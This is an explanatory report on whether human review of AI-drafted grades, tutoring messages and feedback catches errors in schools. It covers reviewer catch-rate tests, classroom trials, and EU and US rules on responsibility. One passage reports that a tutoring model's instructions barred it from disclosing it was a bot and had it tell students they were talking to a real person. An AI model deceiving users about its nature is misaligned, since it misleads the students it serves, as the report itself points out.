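Reviewers also need enough time to read. An 800-word essay takes more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, not counting time to consider the score. If a school allows an hour for 60 such essays, the teacher can't read most of them. The software can record how long each essay was open, and an approval after 15 seconds is good evidence that nobody read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the teacher may have left the essay open while doing something else.

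Long sessions are a problem even without AI. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a 2003 study by Klein, which found that marking many tests without a break makes grading less consistent. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Both findings support breaks and a limit on the number of reviews in a sitting, but neither shows what the limit should be. A school would have to find out by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch.

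Training is the easiest remedy for schools to announce, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Before they started, the radiologists read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, studied 50 example cases with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had already used AI tools for radiology. The radiologists still combined the AI's estimates badly with their own. This doesn't rule out better training. It might work better to have a teacher mark an essay, learn straight away which errors she missed and try again than to give her a lecture about bias, but these experiments didn't test that kind of practice.

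Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. A bonus had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and rewards for accuracy made no significant difference among the radiologists.

Attitudes made more of a difference, and predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation more often accepted wrong suggestions. The published version of *Bias in the Loop* adds that it made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. A few obvious mistakes at the start of a session may therefore not make a reviewer more careful. Since attitudes are hard to change, a school might do better to have a different teacher recheck a sample of each reviewer's approvals.

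### Blind second marking

In blind second marking, another teacher marks the essay without seeing the AI's score or the first teacher's. This can reveal errors the first teacher approved and ones she introduced.

It also avoids a misleading kind of agreement. If two teachers both see the AI's score of 5 and both settle on a 6, they may agree only because they anchored on the same number. Beck and colleagues make this point about research on data labelling, where agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestions can make the labels look better than they are.

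*When LLMs Help* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants with different levels of expertise when both used a rubric to grade students' work in a university course on mathematical proofs. Some of that disagreement might never have appeared if the assistants had started from the model's grades. A school whose staff mark blind might find similar disagreement, and someone would have to settle each difference, which is a lot of work for a whole class but reasonable for a sample.

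### What an approval rate can and can't show

Agilix, which makes Buzz, measures its grading assistant by how often teachers accept its suggestions. According to Agilix Labs' *Teacher acceptance of AI-suggested grades has grown from 48% to 63%* (2026), teachers now approve 63% of suggested grades without edits, up from 48% at launch. The company bases these figures on 3 million pieces of school work and presents the increase as a sign of growing trust.

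It could be one. The suggestions might also have improved, or teachers might have stopped reading them so closely. All three would raise the approval rate, but only one would clearly be good for students.

Suppose two schools each review 1,000 drafts, 40 of which contain a wrong score, and teachers at both approve 630 without edits. At the first school, teachers correct 36 of the wrong scores when they edit the other 370 drafts. At the second, they mostly soften the wording of comments and correct only 10 wrong scores. Both schools have an approval rate of 63%, but the first releases four wrong scores and the second releases 30.

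A very high approval rate can still be a useful warning. If an audit finds that 4% of drafts are wrong and a teacher approves 99.5% of all drafts unchanged, she can't be correcting most of the wrong ones. But if she approves 90% unchanged, she could be correcting all of the wrong ones or none of them.

### Planting errors to test the review

A more direct test is to put drafts with known errors into the review queue and count how many the teacher catches. If she catches 30 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%. With so few drafts, that estimate is uncertain. For a catch rate *d* measured on *n* planted errors, the Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range:

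$$\frac{d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{d(1-d)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *d* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

The school can then estimate how many errors remain after review. If 4% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, there are 40 errors. A teacher who catches 75% of them leaves 10, so 1% of the released scores are wrong. At the ends of the interval, she would leave about 16 or 6 errors. The school has to measure the 4% error rate separately, for example by blind marking a random sample of drafts before anyone reviews them.

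Like the cost rule, this calculation leaves out correct scores that she wrongly changes. If she did this to 1% of the 960 correct scores, the number of errors released would double, so the school should also recheck a sample of the scores she changed.

Overriding the machine's mark does not always correct the error. Many of the marks in the Greek experiment were still well short of the fair one. A teacher who raises a 5 to a 6 when the work deserves an 8 has overridden the machine, but the mark is still two points too low. Counting every override as a catch would include such cases, so it is better to count an error as caught only if the final score is within a point of the right one, or within the margin by which two careful markers would normally differ.

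The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including harsh scores, lenient scores and comments that don't match the essay. A zero on an excellent essay is easy to spot and would make the review look better than it is. The planted drafts should also be rare. Adding 40 of them to 1,000 real drafts that already contain 40 errors nearly doubles the share of wrong drafts, which may make the teacher more alert than usual. Spreading them over a term and several classes reduces this problem.

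Forty planted errors are enough to reveal a very weak review, but not to compare one kind of error with another. If the teacher catches 13 of 20 scores that are too harsh and 17 of 20 that are too lenient, her catch rates are 65% and 85%. But the 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 82% and 64% to 95%, so the difference could easily be chance. A school would need nearly 300 planted errors to estimate even a single catch rate of about 75% to within five percentage points. Several schools that use the same software could pool their results.

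Teachers should know that the school plants errors, even if they don't know which drafts contain them. The results are more useful for fixing the review step than for ranking staff, because if most teachers miss the same kind of error, the cause is probably the screen, the rubric or the workload. The system must keep every planted score out of the gradebook, whatever the teacher decides, because otherwise the test could give a student the wrong mark.

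## Does review work when AI teaches or gives feedback?

In two trials, one of maths tutoring and one of essay feedback, people checked the AI's output before students saw it, and the results were good. Neither trial included students who received unchecked output, so they don't show how much the checking contributed.

### How teaching differs from scoring

A student uses a tutoring message within seconds. *EduWild* (2026), a study of how chatbots set up by teachers fail in real use, gives the example of a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and a bot that replies "Exactly right". The student may then use 54 in every later question that needs 7 × 8. This is harder to correct than a wrong score, which a school can replace, because a teacher has to discover the wrong idea before the student can unlearn it. The student is unlikely to notice the error herself because she is still learning the material.

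Delay also matters more, because a student may be stuck until the message arrives. Review delays correct messages as well as wrong ones, and under the cost rule the wait counts as a cost of review.

Some evidence suggests that even short delays matter. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors whose typical reply times ranged from 2 to 31 seconds. Students sent more messages to the faster ones. In maths sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger test gains. These are only correlations, and they weren't significant in verbal sessions.

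### Supervised tutoring in five UK schools

Eedi is an online maths platform for schools. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Their paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), describes how 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, checked every message LearnLM drafted. They could approve, edit or replace a draft, but had to revise it until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

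Help began when a student got a multiple-choice question wrong. Eedi links each wrong option to a common misconception, so LearnLM received the question, the student's answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the right answer. A general chatbot usually receives much less information.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to live chats. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The student's screen looked the same in both cases.

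Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Afterwards, the tutors found five factual errors and no harmful content. In one error, LearnLM misstated which answer the student had chosen.

Five errors in 3,617 drafts is about 0.1%, but the true rate could be higher. Although the paper describes an audit of all the drafts, the tutors looked for these errors only among those they had edited or replaced. The count therefore leaves out any error that a tutor approved, and reviewers in other experiments approved many errors.

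Most of the 926 edits changed pace or tone rather than facts. About 44% changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a student who had the right answer move on. Tutors said that LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone.

These reasons affect whether review is worth the wait. If 30 students each get eight messages in a lesson and each check takes 20 seconds, the students wait a total of 80 minutes. At the trial's rates, the checks would stop one known kind of factual error about once every three lessons, but would improve the pace of about 27 messages in each lesson. The value of review would depend mostly on how much the changes of pace help students, which the trial didn't measure.

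The table shows the estimated share of students who answered correctly after each kind of help, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any further try on the same topic | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
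| First question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors on the current topic and 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic, which tests whether learning transfers. The 95% interval for the 5.5-point lead runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so there may be no difference, although the researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* calls this a clear advantage, which is too strong.

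Students who got either kind of tutoring did far better on their second try than students who got hints, but this comparison is less reliable. Students could cancel a chat while waiting for a tutor, and the platform then gave them a hint instead. The researchers counted these cases as hints, which may have left the more patient students in the tutoring groups. The delay also meant that students who gave up waiting got a weaker form of help.

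### Essay feedback in an economics course

Feedback on an essay can wait longer than a chat message, so reviewers have more time to check it. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of two assignments, students wrote a draft, received feedback and revised. Each teaching assistant used FeedbackWriter for one assignment and a version without AI for the other. Both versions included the same rubric and a bank of instructors' past comments.

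For each rubric item, FeedbackWriter uses the language model GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay meets the item and draft a comment. The teaching assistant can move the highlight, reverse the judgement, request another comment, insert a past one or write her own. The comment box stays empty until she fills it, so students never get an AI comment by default.

The AI's judgement on each item, by contrast, is already filled in. The assistants reversed 11.3% of these judgements and kept the rest. Keeping a judgement takes no effort, so the ones they kept weren't necessarily checked. An expert who rated 60 of the essays disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of 2,100 items. That is higher than the assistants' 11.3%, so they probably left some wrong judgements in place, though the expert may have been stricter than they were.

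In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before consulting the AI. They also found it too strict more often than too lenient, which they preferred because a wrong "missing" is easier to spot than a wrong "met". However, the Greek teachers left harsh marks largely uncorrected, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers to catch the AI's overly strict judgments.

About half of the assistants' 6,121 comments came from AI suggestions and another 22% from the bank of past comments. They edited nearly one in five of these after inserting them. With the AI, they averaged 10.5 comments on a first draft for one assignment and 15.1 for the other, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without it. In an automated rating, the comments scored as easier to act on and less likely to give away the answer. But the assistants spent about as long on each essay as they did without AI.

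Students who got this feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on their revisions, after adjustment for their first drafts and other factors, an effect of half a standard deviation. However, GPT-4o also scored the revisions, using the same process that had produced the suggestions, so a student who fixed what the model had flagged would naturally score well. Lu and colleagues chose GPT-4o for scoring partly because the assistants' scores varied so much. That is a fair reason, but independent human marking would be more convincing.

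Scores on an optional quiz after the revision showed no significant difference in learning between the feedback groups. The people who marked the quiz did not know which feedback each student had received. Students had practised each idea only once, so the quiz could have missed a small effect.

### The missing comparison

To find out what review adds, researchers would have to compare reviewed AI messages with unreviewed messages from the same AI. Suppose human tutors get 61% of students through the next question and supervised AI gets 66% through. Review adds 8 points if the AI alone would get 58% through, but nothing if it would also get 66% through, and the Eedi results are consistent with either possibility.

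They are even consistent with review doing harm. In one case, LearnLM had asked a student to explain why his answer was right, and the tutor replaced the question with the explanation. That may have spared him some frustration, but it left him less to work out.

So the trials support using AI as these tutors and assistants used it, with expert reviewers and either known misconceptions or a detailed rubric. A school can't conclude from a 74% approval rate that it could drop the review, but the trials don't prove that review is necessary either. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* presents the reversed judgements as a sign that human oversight is important. Some of those corrections surely helped, but the trial never tried replacing the assistants, so it can't show that AI is unable to replace them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this gap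 and call for a direct comparison.

They also cite two studies in which middle school students learned more maths from people and AI together than from AI alone. In one of them (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025), students had human tutoring as well as an AI tutor. Tutoring a student involves much more than approving messages, so the result is only weak evidence about whether review works.

A trial of review itself would have to be larger than Eedi's. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups with an average success rate *p*, the usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each group is

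$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

With *p* = 0.635 and *δ* = 0.055, this gives about 1,200 answers per group, and more if the same students answer several times. Eedi's comparison on the next topic had 376 answers after human tutoring and 328 after supervised LearnLM.

### The case for releasing practice feedback at once

Without unreviewed AI feedback, a student practising alone would often get no feedback. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student who found an AI grader very helpful when studying late, with nobody available to respond. If the feedback is wrong, the harm is usually small, and the student's next test may reveal the error.

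Northcutt and colleagues provide the best evidence that unreviewed AI can teach. They gave 2,383 adults a practice version of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, then an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos. Nobody checked the AI's messages. On a second test, the AI groups gained about 6 percentage points more than the video group, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. Their gain was 0.6 points smaller than that of the human tutors' students, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points smaller to 1.0 larger, well within the margin of about 4 points that the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent. For the verbal test alone, they couldn't establish equivalence.

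Cost strengthens the argument for dropping review of practice help. Eedi and Google estimate that a supervised chat costs £0.86. Almost all of that pays for the tutor, and less than half a penny pays for the AI, so a school that dropped review could offer far more practice help for the same money.

This evidence is limited because the participants in the GRE study were paid adults, and a 13-year-old may be worse at spotting a bad explanation. The researchers also tested them straight after the session and had no group that practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from the practice itself. The company Handshake AI funded the work. In a separate online experiment, *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), instant AI feedback also led to as much learning as fixed feedback from educators, but again outside a classroom.

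A more serious objection is that students don't notice some of the errors that matter most. Orgill and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) deliberately introduced mistakes into an automatic grader's marks. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect a mistake, while the opposite error harmed only some students.

Unreviewed help can also do harm even when every message is correct. Northcutt and colleagues cite a high school maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A reviewer who checked only for accuracy would approve a correct answer given too soon. Better instructions to the model and regular tests without AI would probably do more to prevent this than having a person approve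 each message.

On balance, immediate release is reasonable for ungraded practice where software can check the answers and the student would otherwise get little help. It is much harder to justify for a long explanation of a new topic, because there is no answer key and the student has nothing to compare the explanation with.

### What students think of unreviewed feedback

Students like fast feedback but don't fully trust it. Orgill and colleagues had 155 programming students try an AI grader that commented instantly on their explanations of code. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average support was about 1.0 for using it to prepare for exams and about 0.8 for letting it grade exams. Some wrote that it was fine for practice but that a person should verify real grades. Course staff already checked automatic exam grades, which may have made the students more comfortable with AI grading.

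Students surveyed by Orgill and colleagues were divided over whether they would rather wait a week for a person's feedback or get AI feedback instantly. The average answer was almost exactly neutral in both groups (−0.02 and −0.05), with a wide spread. These figures don't support Orgill and colleagues' claim that the students preferred instant AI feedback.

Other studies also find mixed results. In *SlideItRight* (2025), 88% of students said AI feedback gave them something to act on, compared with 68% for human feedback, but 50% found it reliable, compared with 82% for human feedback. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) cites a synthesis of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning, although students tended to view human feedback more favourably. It notes that these studies can't separate the effect of who gave the feedback from that of what it said.

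The content is probably part of the reason. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know the source rejected over 40% of AI comments on their academic writing but under 20% of instructors' comments. The label may matter less once a tutor makes a mistake. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found no consistent difference in how students reacted to a tutor's errors when they believed the tutor was human and when they believed it was AI.

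Students interviewed for *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) wanted a person to oversee AI feedback, but most couldn't tell which feedback AI had helped write. They therefore have to rely on the school to tell them whether anyone has checked it. In the Eedi trial, students knew that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM's instructions barred it from revealing that it was a bot and included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That claim is arguably true as long as a tutor approves every message, but a school that used the same instructions without a tutor would be lying to its students.

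### Supervising many students at once

One tutor can approve AI-drafted messages in several chats at once, but in a small test after the Eedi trial, this only modestly increased the estimated number of chats completed per hour. Six tutors ran chats while six others played students. A tutor could handle 2.3 chats at once on average when working alone and 3.5 when using LearnLM's drafts. But the supervised chats took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number completed per hour rose only from 35 to 41.

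That pace also leaves little time for checking. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, so if each turn needs a draft, the tutor has to handle one about every 11 seconds. The simulation measured only when tutors could no longer cope, and they may begin to miss errors much earlier. A school could find out when that happens by planting errors in practice chats and gradually adding more chats.

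Delayed release suits work that students don't need back immediately, such as essay drafts. An assistant can review the whole batch before students see any comments. For live chat, the software could hold each message for ten seconds, then send it unless the tutor stops it. This limits the wait, but messages no longer need the tutor's approval, so a distracted tutor would let everything through.

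A school can avoid most of the delay by reviewing reusable content once. On Eedi, for example, someone writes a hint for each wrong option in advance, and the platform shows it as soon as a student picks that option. If a hint takes five minutes to review and 500 students see it, the review takes 0.6 seconds per student. But a fixed hint can't respond to what a student says next, which may be why hints did worse than tutoring in the trial.

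AI can make content written by people more flexible by choosing which parts to show each student. Orgill and colleagues describe a system by Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) in which a language model identifies which part of a mathematical proof is missing or weak, then the student sees feedback that a person wrote for that problem. Students who used it scored 11% better on their proofs than students who didn't, although only about half were satisfied with it. Because a person wrote the feedback, the model can't make up a false explanation, though it can still pick the wrong comment.

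For low-stakes hints, a school could release every hint immediately and alert the teacher to signs of trouble, such as a student saying twice that she is still confused. In the GRE study, students could press a button to dispute an answer. With one AI tutor, they disputed about 11% of the maths practice answers. At that rate, a class of 30 doing ten problems each would send the teacher 33 alerts in a lesson, too many to deal with while teaching. The software could group the alerts by problem, so that the teacher looks first at an answer that several students have disputed.

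Alerts like these still depend on somebody noticing a problem. A student who is told that 7 × 8 is 54 has no reason to press the button, so the software should also check the arithmetic before it sends the reply.

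## Who is responsible for the decision, and what do the rules require?

When a wrong grade reaches a student's record, at least four parties may share responsibility. A developer trained the language model, a vendor built it into a grading tool, a school chose the tool and set the workload, and a teacher approved the score. The gradebook may show only the teacher's name. Many rules on AI in education call for a person somewhere in the process, but few ensure that this person has a real chance of catching a mistake.

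### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

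One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but describing only those mistakes leaves out how the automation had shaped their job and skills.

The same thing could happen on a much smaller scale in grading. Suppose a tool shows the score but requires another click to see the essay, and the school gives teachers one minute per essay. A teacher approves a score that is ten points too low, and a parent complains. The vendor and the school can both reply that the teacher had the final say.

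A reviewer needs four things before it is fair to hold her responsible for a score:

- information, including the student's work and the rubric as well as the score
- time to read the work
- authority to change the score without asking permission or being penalised for slowing the queue
- training in the mistakes that this particular tool tends to make

The vendor controls much of the information a reviewer needs, and the school controls the reviewer's time and authority. Training depends on both, because a school can't teach its staff about faults that the vendor hasn't disclosed. If a reviewer lacks information, time, authority or training, whoever failed to provide it should answer for the resulting errors. A teacher who has all four and approves scores without reading the essays is responsible for what she misses. But she can't fairly be held responsible for a fault that no single essay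 reveals, such as a setting that takes three points off every student's score.

### Which education tools the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act requires versions of several of these conditions, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It places most duties on the "provider", which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. Usually the grading vendor is the provider and the school is the deployer. The developer of the underlying model has to agree in writing to supply the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

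Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. In *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission gives examples of how it applies the list.

| Tool | Status | Main reason |
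|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for work that counts towards a final mark | High-risk | It affects the final evaluation |
| Reports on students' progress, which teachers use when setting grades | High-risk | It affects grades indirectly |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk | It affects the level of education |
| Gives students feedback on pronunciation | Not covered | Teachers don't use it for grades |
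| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not covered | It doesn't monitor a test |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt | It does a narrow procedural task |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' past grading | Exempt | A person investigates each flag |

The first example covers tools that only propose grades, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a teacher approve each grade. The second shows that a tool's status can depend on how teachers use its output. A practice tutor that reports each student's strengths and weaknesses may be outside the list until teachers are meant to use those reports for end-of-year grades.

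Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
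- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the second and third conditions, whether a tool is exempt can depend on whether the teacher marks first. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given may be exempt, while one that proposes marks for her to approve is not. The exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to build tools that let the teacher mark first, which also prevents the tool's suggestions from anchoring her judgment.

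However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as ability or behaviour, so many tools that build up a picture of each student over time could be ineligible for the exemption. The provider first judges whether its own product is exempt, but it must document its reasons before selling the product, register it and show regulators the documentation on request.

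It is hard to tell which teaching software counts as high-risk. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the results only steer a student's learning, so the Singapore tool that infers which concepts a student has mastered would probably be high-risk if a European school used it. Yet in the European Commission's view, Annex III doesn't cover a learning companion that adapts materials and pace for neurodivergent students, because the companion's purpose isn't to assess them. Software can hardly adapt the pace without estimating how the student is doing. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

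### What the vendor must build and the school must do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to stop it or override its decisions. But oversight can also mean monitoring, so a school might comply without anyone approving each grade.

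Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

They also point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, while the bias occurs at the deployer, where organisational factors such as workload can contribute to it. For example, a vendor could put a warning about the bias on every screen, but a school could still give each teacher 200 essays to check in an evening. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since training didn't stop the radiologists from using AI advice badly.

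Articles 26 and 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, set out the school's own duties. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list includes two of the four conditions for fair responsibility. It doesn't include time, but it would be hard to argue that a teacher with no time to read had the necessary support.

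The school must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. If the school controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months. That is short for a school record, since a log from a June exam could be deleted before a student learns in January that the grade has kept her out of a course. But the period must also suit the system's purpose, which is a reason to keep grading logs at least until the last appeal deadline.

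A school might do much less than Article 26 is meant to require. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart can show that a head of department is responsible for AI grading without showing whether she has read any essays.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. A school covered by this rule must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The school therefore has to plan human review before it uses the system, but a written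 plan doesn't show that the review catches errors.

A school can also take on the vendor's duties without realising it. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If a school starts using an ordinary chatbot to grade final exams, it could become responsible for technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and registration. Few schools could manage that. The chatbot's developer normally has to help the new provider, but not if it has clearly stated, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The school could then have to meet these duties alone.

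The rules are less clear when a teacher grades with AI on her own account without telling the school. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, but grading is part of her job. A school that has never said whether teachers may grade with AI will find it harder to argue that it played no part in the decision.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk AI systems in education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The postponement covers the classification rules, the Article 14 design requirements and the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 25 to 27.

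A school that buys a grading tool before December 2027 may have even longer to comply. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private school using an unchanged product might therefore never have to follow these rules. The exemption matters less if replacing the underlying language model, which vendors do often, counts as a significant design change.

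The amendment also weakened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support staff in developing that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. When Article 26 takes effect, it will set a higher standard for staff who oversee high-risk systems.

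### When approval doesn't make a decision human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A practice quiz score wouldn't qualify, but a grade that determines whether a student can enter a course probably would. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

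The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for a school to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a teacher click "approve". The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the company for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

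The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know that logic. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the ruling depended on the fact that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

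The court didn't rule on grading, where the roles are a little different. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations with their own purposes, whereas a grading vendor usually handles data on the school's behalf. But the court looked at how much the score determined the result, and a school could face the same question. If its teachers approve nearly every proposed grade without reading the work, it would struggle to argue that people are making the decisions. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 support this reading. Under them, token human involvement isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

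Teachers may approve a high share of a tool's grades because the tool is accurate or because they review carelessly, so no approval rate marks the point at which a decision becomes automated. To show that teachers made the decisions, a school would need evidence that they read the work and changed grades when they found mistakes.

Oddly, Article 22 gives a student more protection when a teacher approves an automated decision without reviewing it than when the review is real. If the review is real, the article doesn't apply, so the student loses the right to contest the decision under it and has to rely on the school's own appeals process. The regulation's introductory text also states that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern children at all, though that text isn't binding in the way an article is.

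The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi, a campaign group that opposed the changes, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped them. The wider GDPR reform was still before the Council and the Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

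### A right to an explanation

The AI Act partly fills this gap for decisions that a person has reviewed. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, even if a teacher made the final choice. It applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

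A useful explanation might be that the tool proposed 71, the teacher approved it after reading the essay, and the student lost points for missing evidence. She could then check that explanation against her essay. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new mark or even a second reading.

It is uncertain whether students can use this right yet. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify education tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A school could argue that until then its tools aren't high-risk and the right doesn't cover them.

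### What American families can correct

In the United States, the main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), helps families correct recording errors but does little to help them dispute a grade. Passed in 1974, it covers schools that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's records and ask the school to amend any that are inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing, and if the family loses, they can add a statement to the record. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

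The US Department of Education has long held that families can use FERPA's process for correcting records to challenge whether a school recorded a grade correctly, but not the judgement behind the grade. Suppose the model misreads an essay and proposes 71 instead of 81. If the teacher approves 71 and the gradebook shows 71, the record is accurate and the family has no claim under FERPA. If she changes the score to 81 but an agent enters 18, the family can demand a correction.

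FERPA therefore covers the mistakes that software can catch most easily. The right to inspect records may be more useful in a grading dispute. If the school kept the AI's proposed score and comments in the student's file, the family may be able to see them and use them in an ordinary grade appeal.

Those appeals depend on state law and local policy, and some states strongly protect the teacher's judgement. Under California's Education Code, the grade a teacher determines is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. The rule long predates language models and doesn't settle whether a teacher has "determined" a grade she approved in three seconds. A family might argue that a model's misreading is a mechanical mistake, and the school would probably reply that the teacher adopted the score.

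Newer state laws often leave the details to schools. A 2025 Ohio law, for example, required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026. A district could comply with a policy that barely covers how a teacher should check a grade proposed by an AI agent.

### English exams and the developers' own rules

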